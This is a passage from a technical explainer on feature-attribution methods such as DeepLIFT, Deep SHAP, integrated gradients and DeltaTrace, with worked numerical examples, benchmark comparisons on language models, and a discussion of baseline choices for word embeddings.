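Rescale solves the saturation example, the capped sum $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), where leave-one-out and gradients both give 0. Shrikumar and colleagues write it as a network with one ReLU:

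| Quantity | Baseline | At (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \max(0, z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient of the ReLU is 0 at $z = -1$, so ordinary backpropagation passes no gradient back through it. The Rescale multiplier is $-1 / -2 = 0.5$. The multipliers from $x_1$ to $z$ and from $h$ to $y$ are both −1, so the multiplier from $x_1$ to $y$ is $(-1)(0.5)(-1) = 0.5$. Each input changed by 1, so each scores 0.5.

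The same calculation works for more words. If ten words feed this unit and any one of them is enough, $z$ changes by −10 while $h$ still changes by −1, so each word scores 0.1, which is also its Shapley value.

Rescale also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. For a ReLU with a threshold of 10, $y = \max(0, x - 10)$, and a baseline of 0, the output and the DeepLIFT score both rise from 0 to 0.1 as $x$ rises from 9.9 to 10.1. Gradient times input rises from 0 to 10.1, because the gradient switches from 0 to 1. This score is 10 too high because it leaves out the constant $-10$ in the formula.

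### The minimum, step by step

Rescale fails when one input cancels another before the activation. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. At (3, 2), with a baseline of zero, the values are:

| Quantity | Baseline | At (3, 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $z = x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
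| $h = \max(0, z)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $y = x_1 - h$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The Rescale multiplier from $z$ to $h$ is $1/1 = 1$. The first input reaches the output directly, with a multiplier of 1, and through $h$, with a multiplier of $1 \times 1 \times (-1) = -1$, so its total multiplier is 0. The second input reaches the output only through $h$, with a multiplier of $(-1) \times 1 \times (-1) = 1$. The scores are $0 \times 3 = 0$ for the first input and $1 \times 2 = 2$ for the second.

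Integrated gradients gives the same scores. The error arises at $z$, where Rescale uses only the net change of 1, so the scores don't reflect that $x_2$ can lower $h$ only because $x_1$ has raised it.

A similar error affects some redundant words. A network that outputs the larger of two word values might compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. At (1, 0.9), the ReLU outputs 0, as it does at the baseline, so Rescale assigns the full output of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, although the output would still be 0.9 without $x_1$. Rescale therefore handles redundancy that comes from one saturated unit, but not all redundancy.

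### RevealCancel

The third rule keeps the increases and decreases in an activation's input separate. Let $\Delta z^+$ be the sum of the changes that raise $z$ and $\Delta z^-$ the sum of those that lower it. For an activation $f$ with baseline input $z_0$, RevealCancel credits the increases with

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z_0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z_0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z_0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z_0 + \Delta z^-)\big]$$

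The first bracket is the effect of adding the increases before the decreases, and the second is the effect of adding them afterwards. The formula for $\Delta h^-$ swaps the increases and the decreases. $\Delta h^+$ and $\Delta h^-$ are the Shapley values of a game whose two players are the increases and the decreases.

In the minimum at (3, 2), $x_1$ raises $z$ by 3 and $x_2$ lowers it by 2:

| | Added first | Added second | Average |
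|---|---|---|---|
| Increase of 3 | $h$ goes from 0 to 3: +3 | $h$ goes from 0 to 1: +1 | +2 |
| Decrease of 2 | $h$ stays at 0: 0 | $h$ goes from 3 to 1: −2 | −1 |

So $x_1$ contributes 2 to $h$ and $x_2$ contributes −1. The output is $x_1 - h$, so $x_1$ scores $3 - 2 = 1$ and $x_2$ scores $0 - (-1) = 1$. These match the Shapley values. For the maximum at (1, 0.9), the same rule gives 0.55 and 0.45.

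Shrikumar and colleagues claim that DeepLIFT can reveal dependencies that other methods miss, but this claim relies on RevealCancel. With Rescale alone, DeepLIFT gets the minimum wrong in the same way as integrated gradients, and on the capped sum both methods give each input 0.5.

RevealCancel needs an addition to the Linear rule for neurons whose positive and negative changes cancel. If one word raises a neuron by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the neuron ends at its baseline value. A multiplier of 0 would satisfy completeness but lose both words' contributions, so Shrikumar and colleagues pass half the weight $w_i$ to each of the next neuron's positive and negative parts.

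The rule is also limited because it separates inputs only by the direction in which they push, then divides the credit within each group in proportion to the inputs' sizes. Both words in the capped sum push the same way, so at (1, 0.5) either version of DeepLIFT gives them 0.67 and 0.33, while their Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25.

RevealCancel can also give credit for activity that never reached the output. Suppose a unit responds only when its input exceeds 5, $f(z) = \max(0, z - 5)$, and the text adds 6 to the input and subtracts 3. The unit outputs 0 in both runs, so Rescale gives both effects 0. RevealCancel also takes into account the unit's output with the 6 alone, which would be 1, and gives +0.5 and −0.5. If inputs below the threshold are noise, Rescale is the better choice.

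### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested their rules on handwritten digits and simulated DNA. Their digit network, trained on the standard MNIST images, labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly. They used each attribution method to choose pixels whose removal should turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the new digit from its score for the original one. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 20% of the image, and measured how far the model's log-odds moved towards the new digit.

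Across 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backward-pass methods. Using Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients, with either 5 or 10 steps along its path, did about as well as gradient times input. Since integrated gradients should do better under saturation, the researchers conclude that saturation is rare in this model. The advantage of RevealCancel must then come from something else, such as cancellation within the network.

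The DNA experiment tested a dependency directly. Each sequence had 200 letters, drawn at random from A, C, G and T, into which the researchers inserted up to three copies of each of two motifs, short patterns where the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether a sequence had both motifs, whether it had GATA1, and whether it had TAL1. The first question resembles the minimum, because neither motif is enough alone.

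A good attribution for that question should credit both motifs, and should credit them more when they occur together. The methods failed in different ways:

- **Guided backpropagation times input**, a gradient method that discards negative gradients, gave TAL1 positive scores even for the question about GATA1. It also failed to show that the two motifs work together.
- **Gradient times input** jumped sharply once a letter sequence matched a motif well enough, and then hardly distinguished good matches from excellent ones. This is the threshold problem, and it gave weak chance matches too much credit.
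- **Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale** sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a score of zero or less for the question about both motifs.

RevealCancel fixed the last problem, but using it in every layer added noise. The first layers detect motifs, and RevealCancel can assign credit to chance matches even when the detector does not fire. The best version used Rescale in those layers and RevealCancel in the final, fully connected layer. This version also split the credit among repeated motifs, so each of three TAL1 copies scored less than a single copy would.

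Shrikumar and colleagues had earlier tested their 2016 version of DeepLIFT on a network they trained to recognise DNA sequences that contain both "GATA" and "CAGATG". In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient times input missed "GATA". That version had no RevealCancel rule, so simpler rules can find cooperating patterns in some networks, though not reliably, as the 2017 results show.

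Neither paper tested text. The DNA task is closer to text because it has discrete letters and short patterns that affect each other's meaning. But the researchers knew where they had put the motifs and could choose the best mixture of rules by looking at the results. Someone explaining a language model doesn't have known correct answers to check against, and must decide in advance which layers contain noise.

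### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee noticed that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the baseline is the average input, the features are independent, and the network is close to linear. They therefore proposed Deep SHAP, which keeps the chain rule but takes every multiplier from a Shapley value:

$$m_{x_i \to t} = \frac{\phi_i(t)}{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]}$$

Here $\phi_i(t)$ is the Shapley value of input $i$ for one small component $t$ of the network, and $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ is the input's average value. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for a weighted sum, a maximum or an activation with one input. Deep SHAP computes them for each component and multiplies the results through the network.

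The change matters most for a maximum. The 2016 DeepLIFT rule gives all the credit to the largest input. For the three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, the first man would get the whole \$5. Deep SHAP gives the first two men their Shapley values of \$3 and \$2.

According to the SHAP library's documentation, its version of Deep SHAP averages over many background samples instead of using one average input. The scores then add up to the model's output minus its average output on those samples. The two approaches can give different totals. For a ReLU with an input of 2 and background values of −1 and 1, the average background value is 0, so a single baseline gives a score of 2. Using each background value separately gives scores of 2 and 1, which average to 1.5. This equals the output, 2, minus the average background output, 0.5.

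Despite its name, Deep SHAP does not generally return SHAP values. It combines Shapley values computed for each component, but one component's effect can depend on another's, so the result can differ from the Shapley values of the whole network. The error can be large, as the minimum shows. Its ReLU has one input, so that input's Shapley value is the full change $\Delta h$, as under Rescale. With a single baseline of zero, Deep SHAP therefore gives the two inputs 0 and 2, but their exact Shapley values are 1 and 1.

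Lundberg and Lee also repeated the digit experiment with 20 images, turning an 8 into a 3. Methods closer to Shapley values did better, and the 2017 version of DeepLIFT improved on the original. The comparison with LIME and Kernel SHAP is less direct because they explained the network's final output, while both DeepLIFT versions explained the layer before it.

### Which rules the software applies

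Anyone who cites DeepLIFT's ability to find dependencies should check which rules produced the scores. According to its *DeepLift* page, Captum supports only Rescale and will add RevealCancel in later releases. An R package from bips-hb offers both rules.

As of mid-2026, Captum's code does more than that page describes. Besides Rescale for activations, it has rules for multiplication, division, minimum, maximum and matrix multiplication, which split the joint effect of two changing inputs evenly. The code for these rules follows the SHAP library, which, according to its project description, uses Shapley equations for maximums, softmax, products and divisions. These rules do not implement RevealCancel, because each activation still has only one input, which already combines the increases and decreases.

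DeepLIFT software uses ordinary gradients for operations that have no special rule. PyHealth, a library for medical models, does this for everything except activations that act on each number separately. Captum's *Algorithms Comparison Matrix* warns that its DeepLIFT replaces gradients for only a small set of nonlinear functions. Captum's code lists no rule for fused attention, which many language models use for speed because it performs the whole attention calculation in a single call. Captum therefore uses ordinary gradients for that call, and completeness can fail.

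Captum can report the "convergence delta", the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output. A large value means some operation lacks a suitable rule. A value near zero is less informative, since Rescale's scores of 0 and 2 for the minimum also satisfy completeness.

### Equivalent networks with different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network computes its output, not just on what the output is. They ask that two networks with the same output for every input always receive the same attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance. Their counterexample consists of two small networks, where $R$ stands for ReLU:

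$$f = R\big(R(x_1) - 1 - R(x_2)\big) \qquad g = R\big(R(x_1 - 1) - R(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, because subtracting 1 before or after the inner ReLU makes no difference when $x_1$ is at least 1, and both outputs are 0 when $x_1$ is below 1. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, both networks output 1.

In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. In $g$, the inner ReLU turns a rise of 3 into a rise of 2, and the outer one passes on its whole change. The Rescale scores are therefore different:

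| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The problem arises because the chain rule lets us multiply derivatives measured at one point across layers, but generally not slopes over larger steps. Integrated gradients avoids this because it uses only true gradients. RevealCancel agrees on both networks here, but it also multiplies slopes over larger steps, so agreement isn't guaranteed in other cases.

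Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could produce either of two such networks for reasons as arbitrary as the random starting weights, and that the explanation should not depend on which. In the example, the scores differ only because one network subtracts a constant before a ReLU and the other after it. The different scores could be defended if they reflected a meaningful difference in how the networks work.

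Captum's code contains a practical case of the same problem. At (3, 2), the even split gives scores of 1 and 1 if a programmer writes the minimum with PyTorch's built-in function, but the scores are 0 and 2 if the programmer uses a ReLU. Completeness holds in both cases, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

### Products

The second objection concerns networks that multiply two values that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues showed that Rescale is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the gradient at each activation replaced by the average slope between baseline and input. This makes DeepLIFT easy to program and explains why it usually resembles integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along a path, while Rescale averages each activation's slope separately and multiplies the averages.

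In this formulation, a product keeps its ordinary derivative, which treats the other factor as fixed. Ancona and colleagues give the example $R(x_1 - 1) \cdot R(x_2)$. At (3, 2) with a baseline of zero, the factors are 2 and 2 and the output is 4. Each input's score is its own factor multiplied by the other, so each scores 4 and the total is 8. Integrated gradients gives about 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to 4.

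They found the same problem in an LSTM, a recurrent network that uses multiplication to control what it remembers. On IMDB film reviews, its DeepLIFT scores differed substantially from those of integrated gradients. The two methods agreed closely on the tasks where the networks had no such multiplication. On a very shallow network for the same reviews, all the methods they compared gave nearly the same scores, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. Agreement between methods on a simple classifier is therefore little evidence that they would agree on a more complex one.

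The objection applies to a version of DeepLIFT with no rule for products. Shrikumar and colleagues included a product rule in their 2016 description, but not among the three rules of 2017. It splits the joint effect equally, so each input in the example would receive a contribution of 2, for a correct total of 4. In 2017 they still listed recurrent networks as an open question.

### Attention and DeltaTrace

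Attention in modern language models requires products. The model computes an attention score by multiplying a query vector from one position by a key vector from another, and after the softmax it multiplies each attention weight by a value vector. Replacing a word can change all of these at once, so the Linear rule, which requires fixed weights, doesn't apply to these products. Rescale and RevealCancel don't apply to the softmax because it has many inputs.

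*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the missing rules. Its method explains the log-probability of a fixed response. It makes one forward pass with the original prompt and another with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the words to be explained. It then makes one backward pass, which, as in DeepLIFT, divides each operation's observed change among that operation's inputs. Liang and colleagues call the resulting multipliers "secant slopes", after the straight line through two points on a curve.

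For a product of an attention weight $p$ and a value $v$, they use the averages from the two runs, marked with bars:

$$\Delta(pv) = \bar{p}\,\Delta v + \bar{v}\,\Delta p$$

Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. The average weight is 0.4 and the value changes by 2, so the value gets 0.8. The average value is 2 and the weight changes by 0.4, so the weight also gets 0.8. Ordinary gradients would use the final weight and value instead of the averages and give each 1.2, for a total of 2.4.

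This is the product rule from the 2016 DeepLIFT paper. It is also the Shapley value for a product of two inputs, since it averages each input's effect over both orders of change, weight first and value first.

The softmax rule has to account for competition, because raising one attention weight lowers the others. Let $m_{p,i}$ be the multiplier from weight $i$ to the target score. The multiplier for the corresponding attention score is

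$$m_{z,i} = \ell_i\,(m_{p,i} - \bar{m}_p), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{p_{1,i} - p_{0,i}}{\ln p_{1,i} - \ln p_{0,i}}$$

Here $p_{0,i}$ and $p_{1,i}$ are the weights in the baseline and original runs, and $\bar{m}_p$ is the average of the multipliers, weighted by $\ell_i$. The quantity $\ell_i$ is a kind of average of the two weights, about 0.36 for a weight that rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The ordinary gradient through a softmax has the same form but uses only the weights from the original run.

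These rules can credit redundant positions that a leave-one-out test of attention would miss. In the earlier example of attention self-repair, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. If the baseline run has equal weights and values of 0, the output rises from 0 to 1. Each of the first two positions gets about 0.42 of this change through its value. The remaining 0.17 goes to the changes in the weights, and the softmax rule passes it back to the attention scores.

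Liang and colleagues provide similar rules for the model's other operations, including normalisation, gates and the recurrent memory that some newer models use instead of attention in some layers. They prove that if each rule accounts exactly for the change in its operation's output, the token scores add up to the change in the response's log-probability. Words that made the response less likely can have negative scores, and users can add up token scores to score a sentence or passage.

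### How DeltaTrace performed

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. In some tasks, the model must find several facts hidden in long, irrelevant text. In others, it must follow variable assignments, combine facts from different passages or solve mathematics problems. The examples and stored responses came from an earlier project, FlashTrace, so the team did not choose them to suit its own method.

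DeltaTrace was compared with six other methods, including perturbation, AttnLRP and FlashTrace. Perturbation masks parts of the prompt separately and measures the effect. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. Relevance propagation passes the output backwards, rather than its difference from a baseline, and Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version of it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. FlashTrace traces groups of response tokens back to their sources, then traces the sources of those sources.

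RISE measures how quickly the response's log-probability falls as tokens are masked, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and lower values are better. Recall is the share of the evidence that appears among the top-scoring tokens, and higher values are better. The evidence is either the sentences that state the hidden facts or the assignments that lead to the requested variable. For HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, recall is instead the share of questions for which a method found all the supporting facts.

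| Task and measure | Perturbation | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 keys, RISE | 0.095 | 0.196 | **0.068** | 0.072 |
| Find 4 keys, RISE | 0.239 | 0.263 | **0.113** | 0.145 |
| Find 8 keys, RISE | 0.499 | 0.377 | **0.352** | 0.429 |
| Find 8 values of one key, RISE | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.183 | **0.116** |
| Mathematics, RISE | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | **0.232** |
| HotpotQA, RISE | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.033 | **0.028** |
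| Find 8 keys, recall | 1% | 8% | 8% | **14%** |
| Variable tracking, mean recall | 30% | 79% | 77% | **88%** |
| HotpotQA, recall | 35% | **88%** | 75% | 85% |

DeltaTrace had the best RISE value on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which all asked for several keys, and AttnLRP also did better on the task with eight keys. MAS, a related measure, also reflects whether the size of the scores matches the drop in log-probability. DeltaTrace had the best MAS value on every task except those with four and eight keys.

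The result for eight keys is odd, because DeltaTrace found more of the evidence than any other method, yet masking its top tokens lowered the log-probability more slowly. On this task, the evidence and the words that most affect the response evidently differ. The loss to AttnLRP on HotpotQA matters much less, because there were only 48 questions and the gap between 87.5% and 85.4% is a single question.

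Perturbation's low recall on variable tracking may be due to redundancy, since the reasoning in the response can repeat values from the prompt. DeltaTrace masks all the chosen words together and divides the total effect among them, so it does not depend on each word having a large effect on its own.

The RISE and MAS tests give DeltaTrace an advantage because they mask words with the end-of-sequence token, which is also DeltaTrace's baseline. They therefore measure almost exactly the change that DeltaTrace divides among the words. The recall results depend less on this shared baseline. The comparison also leaves out integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, so it can't show how much the new rules for attention improve on older methods that use a baseline.

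DeltaTrace took a total of 11.4 seconds on 16 examples, compared with 12.2 for the fastest setting of FlashTrace, and used slightly less memory. Its results were similar on Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes attention with recurrent memory. On that model, it beat FlashTrace on RISE in 9 of 13 tasks and on MAS in 12, and its recall on HotpotQA was 96%, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

DeltaTrace also shares a weakness with Rescale that these tests were not designed to reveal. For an activation with one input, its secant slope is the Rescale multiplier, $\Delta y / \Delta x$. If one word raises the activation's input by 3 and another lowers it by 2, DeltaTrace uses only the net change of 1. For a minimum built from a ReLU, it would therefore give the two inputs credits of 0 and 2, as Rescale does. The activations in Qwen3-8B are smooth, unlike ReLUs, so the error may be less extreme, but a word that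 matters only together with another could still get too little credit.

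## Choosing a baseline for word embeddings

DeepLIFT and DeltaTrace divide the difference between two runs of a model, and the user has to make up the input for one of them, the baseline. Integrated gradients and SHAP need a similar choice. For text, the choice can change a score's size and sign and how the words rank, and researchers who compared baselines have reached opposite conclusions about which is best.

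### Why text has no black image

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a black image is a suitable baseline for object recognition networks because it is a valid input, people see nothing in it, and the network's score for it is near zero.

No baseline for text is reliably a valid input, free of meaning, and the same length as the text being explained. An ordinary word is a valid input, but it always means something. An empty text has no meaning, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compare the text with the baseline position by position, which requires the two to have the same number of tokens. A vector of zeros fits any position but is not normally the embedding of any word. The vocabulary also contains special tokens, such as the padding token that fills short texts up to a standard length, but nobody designed the model to read a text made only of padding.

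A baseline can have a low score and still contain features that affect the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If this picture were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the altered microscope. Similarly, a sentiment classifier may score "The film lasts two hours" as neutral, but attributions measured against that sentence also reflect its words.

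### How the baseline changes a score

Suppose a model's score is the sum of one number per word, $w \cdot e$, where $e$ is the word's embedding and $w = (1, 1)$. A word with the embedding (2, 1) adds 3 to the score, and a word with the embedding (0.5, 1) adds 1.5. Against a baseline vector $b$, each word's attribution is $w \cdot e - w \cdot b$:

| Baseline vector | Its own contribution | Score for (2, 1) | Score for (0.5, 1) |
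|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (2.5, 1) | 3.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

Because the model is linear, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Baseline Shapley and leave-one-out with replacement all give these scores. The first word counts as evidence for the class with two of the baselines and as evidence against it with the third. Each score is correct for its baseline. If (2, 1) is the embedding of "good" and (2.5, 1) is the embedding of "superb", the score of −0.5 means that "good" raises the rating less than "superb" would.

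In this model, changing the baseline shifts both scores by the same amount, so the first word always has the higher score. But some researchers rank words by the absolute value of their scores, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does in tests of models that answer questions about images. With that ranking, the second word comes first when the baseline is (2.5, 1).

A word whose embedding equals the baseline scores zero however the model uses it, because every formula either multiplies by the difference $x_i - b_i$ or measures the effect of replacing $x_i$ with $b_i$, which are identical. The same applies to single dimensions. With a baseline of (1, 1), the second dimension of (2, 1) scores zero even though its weight is 1.

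Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) show in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* how a baseline that resembles the evidence can hide it in medical images. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are missing, which is a sign of disease. A baseline of zeros is close to those values, so they get almost no credit. In text, the problem arises mainly when the baseline consists of real words. If the baseline is "the" at every position, each "the" in the text scores zero.

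### The candidates

| Candidate | Vector at each position | Has the model met it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | All zeros | No |
| Learned | One vector fitted for the purpose | No |
| Padding | Embedding of the padding token | Usually with an instruction to ignore it |
| Mask | Embedding of the token that hides words | Only if its training hid words |
| Average | Mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary | No |
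| End of sequence | Embedding of the token that ends a text | Yes, but as a boundary |
| Several, averaged | Embeddings of other real texts | Yes, each text by itself |

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) also lists the "unknown" token, which some models use for words outside their vocabulary, as a possible baseline. It tests eight versions of integrated gradients, which vary in their baseline, their number of steps, and whether they use logits or probabilities.

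Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the **zero vector**, which they used for the question classifier in which "charles" turned out to be a trigger. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance.

This argument is weaker for models that rescale embeddings before using them. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Liang and colleagues explain with DeltaTrace, uses RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

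$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the model then multiplies the result by learned weights. The vectors (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) both become about (1.26, 0.63), so their lengths don't affect the next calculation. A copy of the original vector bypasses this step, so length still has some effect, but a short embedding doesn't necessarily have a weak effect on the output. The rescaling also makes the output change abruptly near zero, so integrated gradients may need more steps there.

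**Learned.** De Cao and colleagues object that setting an embedding to zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information. DiffMask therefore learns its baseline vector $b$, using

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a word that stays and 0 for a word that goes. During training, the method looks for masks and a single vector $b$ that together remove as many words as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. This avoids guessing which vector is neutral. However, the training rewards any vector that preserves predictions. If most of the texts were positive reviews, a slightly positive vector might do better than a neutral one, so a learned baseline needs the same checks as any other.

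### Padding or mask tokens

BERT and similar models learn by filling in words hidden behind a mask token. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argues that this makes the mask token a better baseline than padding. Training adjusts the mask embedding to stand in for any word, so ideally it is no closer to one word than to another. The padding embedding gets no such training and could lie close to a word with a definite meaning.

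Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but for a conflicting reason. They suggest that training does change the padding embedding, which would explain why padding is not neutral. A reader can check a particular model by finding the words closest to its padding vector.

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output on inputs made entirely of one token or the other:

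| Input | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

At 50 tokens, the model outputs 0.08 for the mask baseline and 0.69 for the padding baseline. If it output 3 for a review of that length, the attributions would sum to 2.92 with the mask baseline and 2.31 with the padding baseline. For very short texts, neither baseline's output is close to zero, so a check at one length is weak evidence about other lengths.

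Zero is also the right target for only some scores. It makes sense for a network with hundreds of classes, where a baseline should give each class a probability near zero. With two classes, a probability of zero for "positive" means the model is certain the baseline is negative. The neutral probability is 0.5, or a difference of zero between the two logits. For the log-probability of a fixed response, zero is the wrong target because it would mean the model is certain to produce the response without any of the words in question.

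Enguehard also compared the two tokens by removing the top-scoring 20% of words and measuring the fall in the predicted probability. A larger fall suggests a better attribution. These are the results for film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank:

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
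| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.053 | 0.170 | 0.078 | 0.093 | 0.061 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |

The mask token improved integrated gradients on all three models, by about half or more. Gradient times input uses neither token, so it serves as a control. Its results hardly changed, so the improvement probably comes from the baseline and not from a change in the test. Enguehard's log-odds measure is less trustworthy. On BERT, gradient times input went from −0.454 with padding to −0.263 with the mask token, which can only mean that the test changed.

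By contrast, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found that the mask token was consistently the worst baseline, though the differences were small. They compared it with zero, padding and average baselines on BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They ran integrated gradients with 300 steps on four sets of tweets, film reviews and personal stories. The mask token did worst both when they removed the top-scoring words and when they kept only those words, while the other three baselines performed about equally well.

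The mask token's one advantage in Aghababaei and colleagues' study was that its scores came closest to satisfying completeness for a given number of steps. The zero vector was slightly behind, and padding and the average embedding were well behind. But the zero vector gave baseline outputs nearer to zero than the mask token did at every length, so they chose it as the best compromise.

The type of model can't explain the disagreement, since Enguehard's mask token also performed best on a version of RoBERTa. The tasks differed, and training for a particular task can change how a model responds to mask tokens. Enguehard also did not include a separate zero baseline. These studies support testing the mask token first on a BERT-type classifier, but not assuming it will perform best.

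### Average embeddings and sets of baselines

Averaging all the embeddings in the vocabulary gives a baseline at the centre of the space, which seems not to favour any word. The average may not resemble any real word, though, and if it is unweighted, a rare token influences it as much as "the" does. In Aghababaei and colleagues' tests, this baseline ranked words about as well as the zero vector did, but it had the highest baseline output on long texts, so the sum of the scores was further from the model's actual output.

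Another option is to compute attributions against several baselines and average the results, as the SHAP library's Deep SHAP does. Geiger and colleagues describe a version of integrated gradients called expected gradients, which draws its baselines from the training data. A word that matches one baseline will usually differ from the others, so it no longer automatically gets an attribution of zero.

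Averaging can hide how much the answer depends on the baseline. For the word (2, 1), the three baselines in the earlier example give 3, 1 and −0.5. Their average is 1.17, which is positive even though one of the three values is negative. With text, mixing reviews by position also produces nonsense, because the third word of one review has nothing to do with the third word of another.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to build a separate baseline for each input. They want it to score near neutral, look realistic and stay close to the original. An example is a generated image of how the same patient would look without the disease. On three medical datasets, these baselines gave better attributions than zeros, noise, blurred images or random training examples.

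The equivalent for text is a minimal edit, such as changing "I hate the movie" to "I watched the movie". The person who writes the edit decides in advance which words can receive credit. Here, "hate" gets the whole difference because the other words are the same in both sentences and must score zero. An edited sentence is therefore useful for measuring the effect of a known contrast, but much less useful for discovering which words matter.

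### Models that never learned from masks

Most language models that write text are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that such models have no suitable baseline. Their training never includes a position with its word hidden, so they haven't learned how to respond to a zero vector or an arbitrary mask token. A model trained to fill in masked words, by contrast, has learned to treat a mask as missing information.

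The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, is trained to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced with masks. BERT's training masks only about 15% of tokens. An input made entirely of masks is therefore similar to some of Steerling-8B's training inputs but unusual for BERT, which may be one reason the mask token gives mixed results as a baseline on BERT-type models.

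A baseline familiar to the model does not remove the other difficulties. Steerling-8B uses leave-one-out, scoring each token by how much the logit falls when a mask replaces that token alone. Two redundant words can still score zero each, even if the model handles the mask well.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses mask tokens as the baseline for large language models. For "He is a green hand", it replaces "green" with a mask token and states that this removes the word's meaning without creating an unfamiliar input. It is right that zero and average vectors can add artificial signals. But a special token is neutral only if training made it so, and Enguehard notes that GPT-2, for example, has no mask token. The claim that a mask token is neutral for an autoregressive model therefore needs evidence from that model.

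DeltaTrace uses the end-of-sequence token as its baseline. This token has a trained embedding, but in training it usually marks the boundary between documents, so a row of them in the middle of a prompt may lead the model to treat everything before it as a separate text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids tokens that begin or end a sequence because they can act as attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention whatever the text contains. Its experiments replace words with padding, but the padding token it uses for Qwen models is also the end-of-sequence token, so the problem may remain for those models.

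*Jacobian Scopes* ran its full comparison of attribution methods twice, once replacing removed words with zero vectors and once with padding. With padding, one of its own methods had the best or equal best average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama and Qwen, its ranking relative to the competing methods was the same with both baselines. Changing the baseline therefore doesn't always change how methods rank, though this doesn't show that the scores for individual words stay the same.

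Two other options avoid unfamiliar tokens. One is to replace the original words with ordinary ones, for example "Palm Coast" with "Seattle". The other, which Madsen and colleagues used in 2024, is to train the model further on masked texts until the mask is familiar. This changes the model, however, so the attributions describe the new version, not the one that produced the original output.

### Deleting and replacing words

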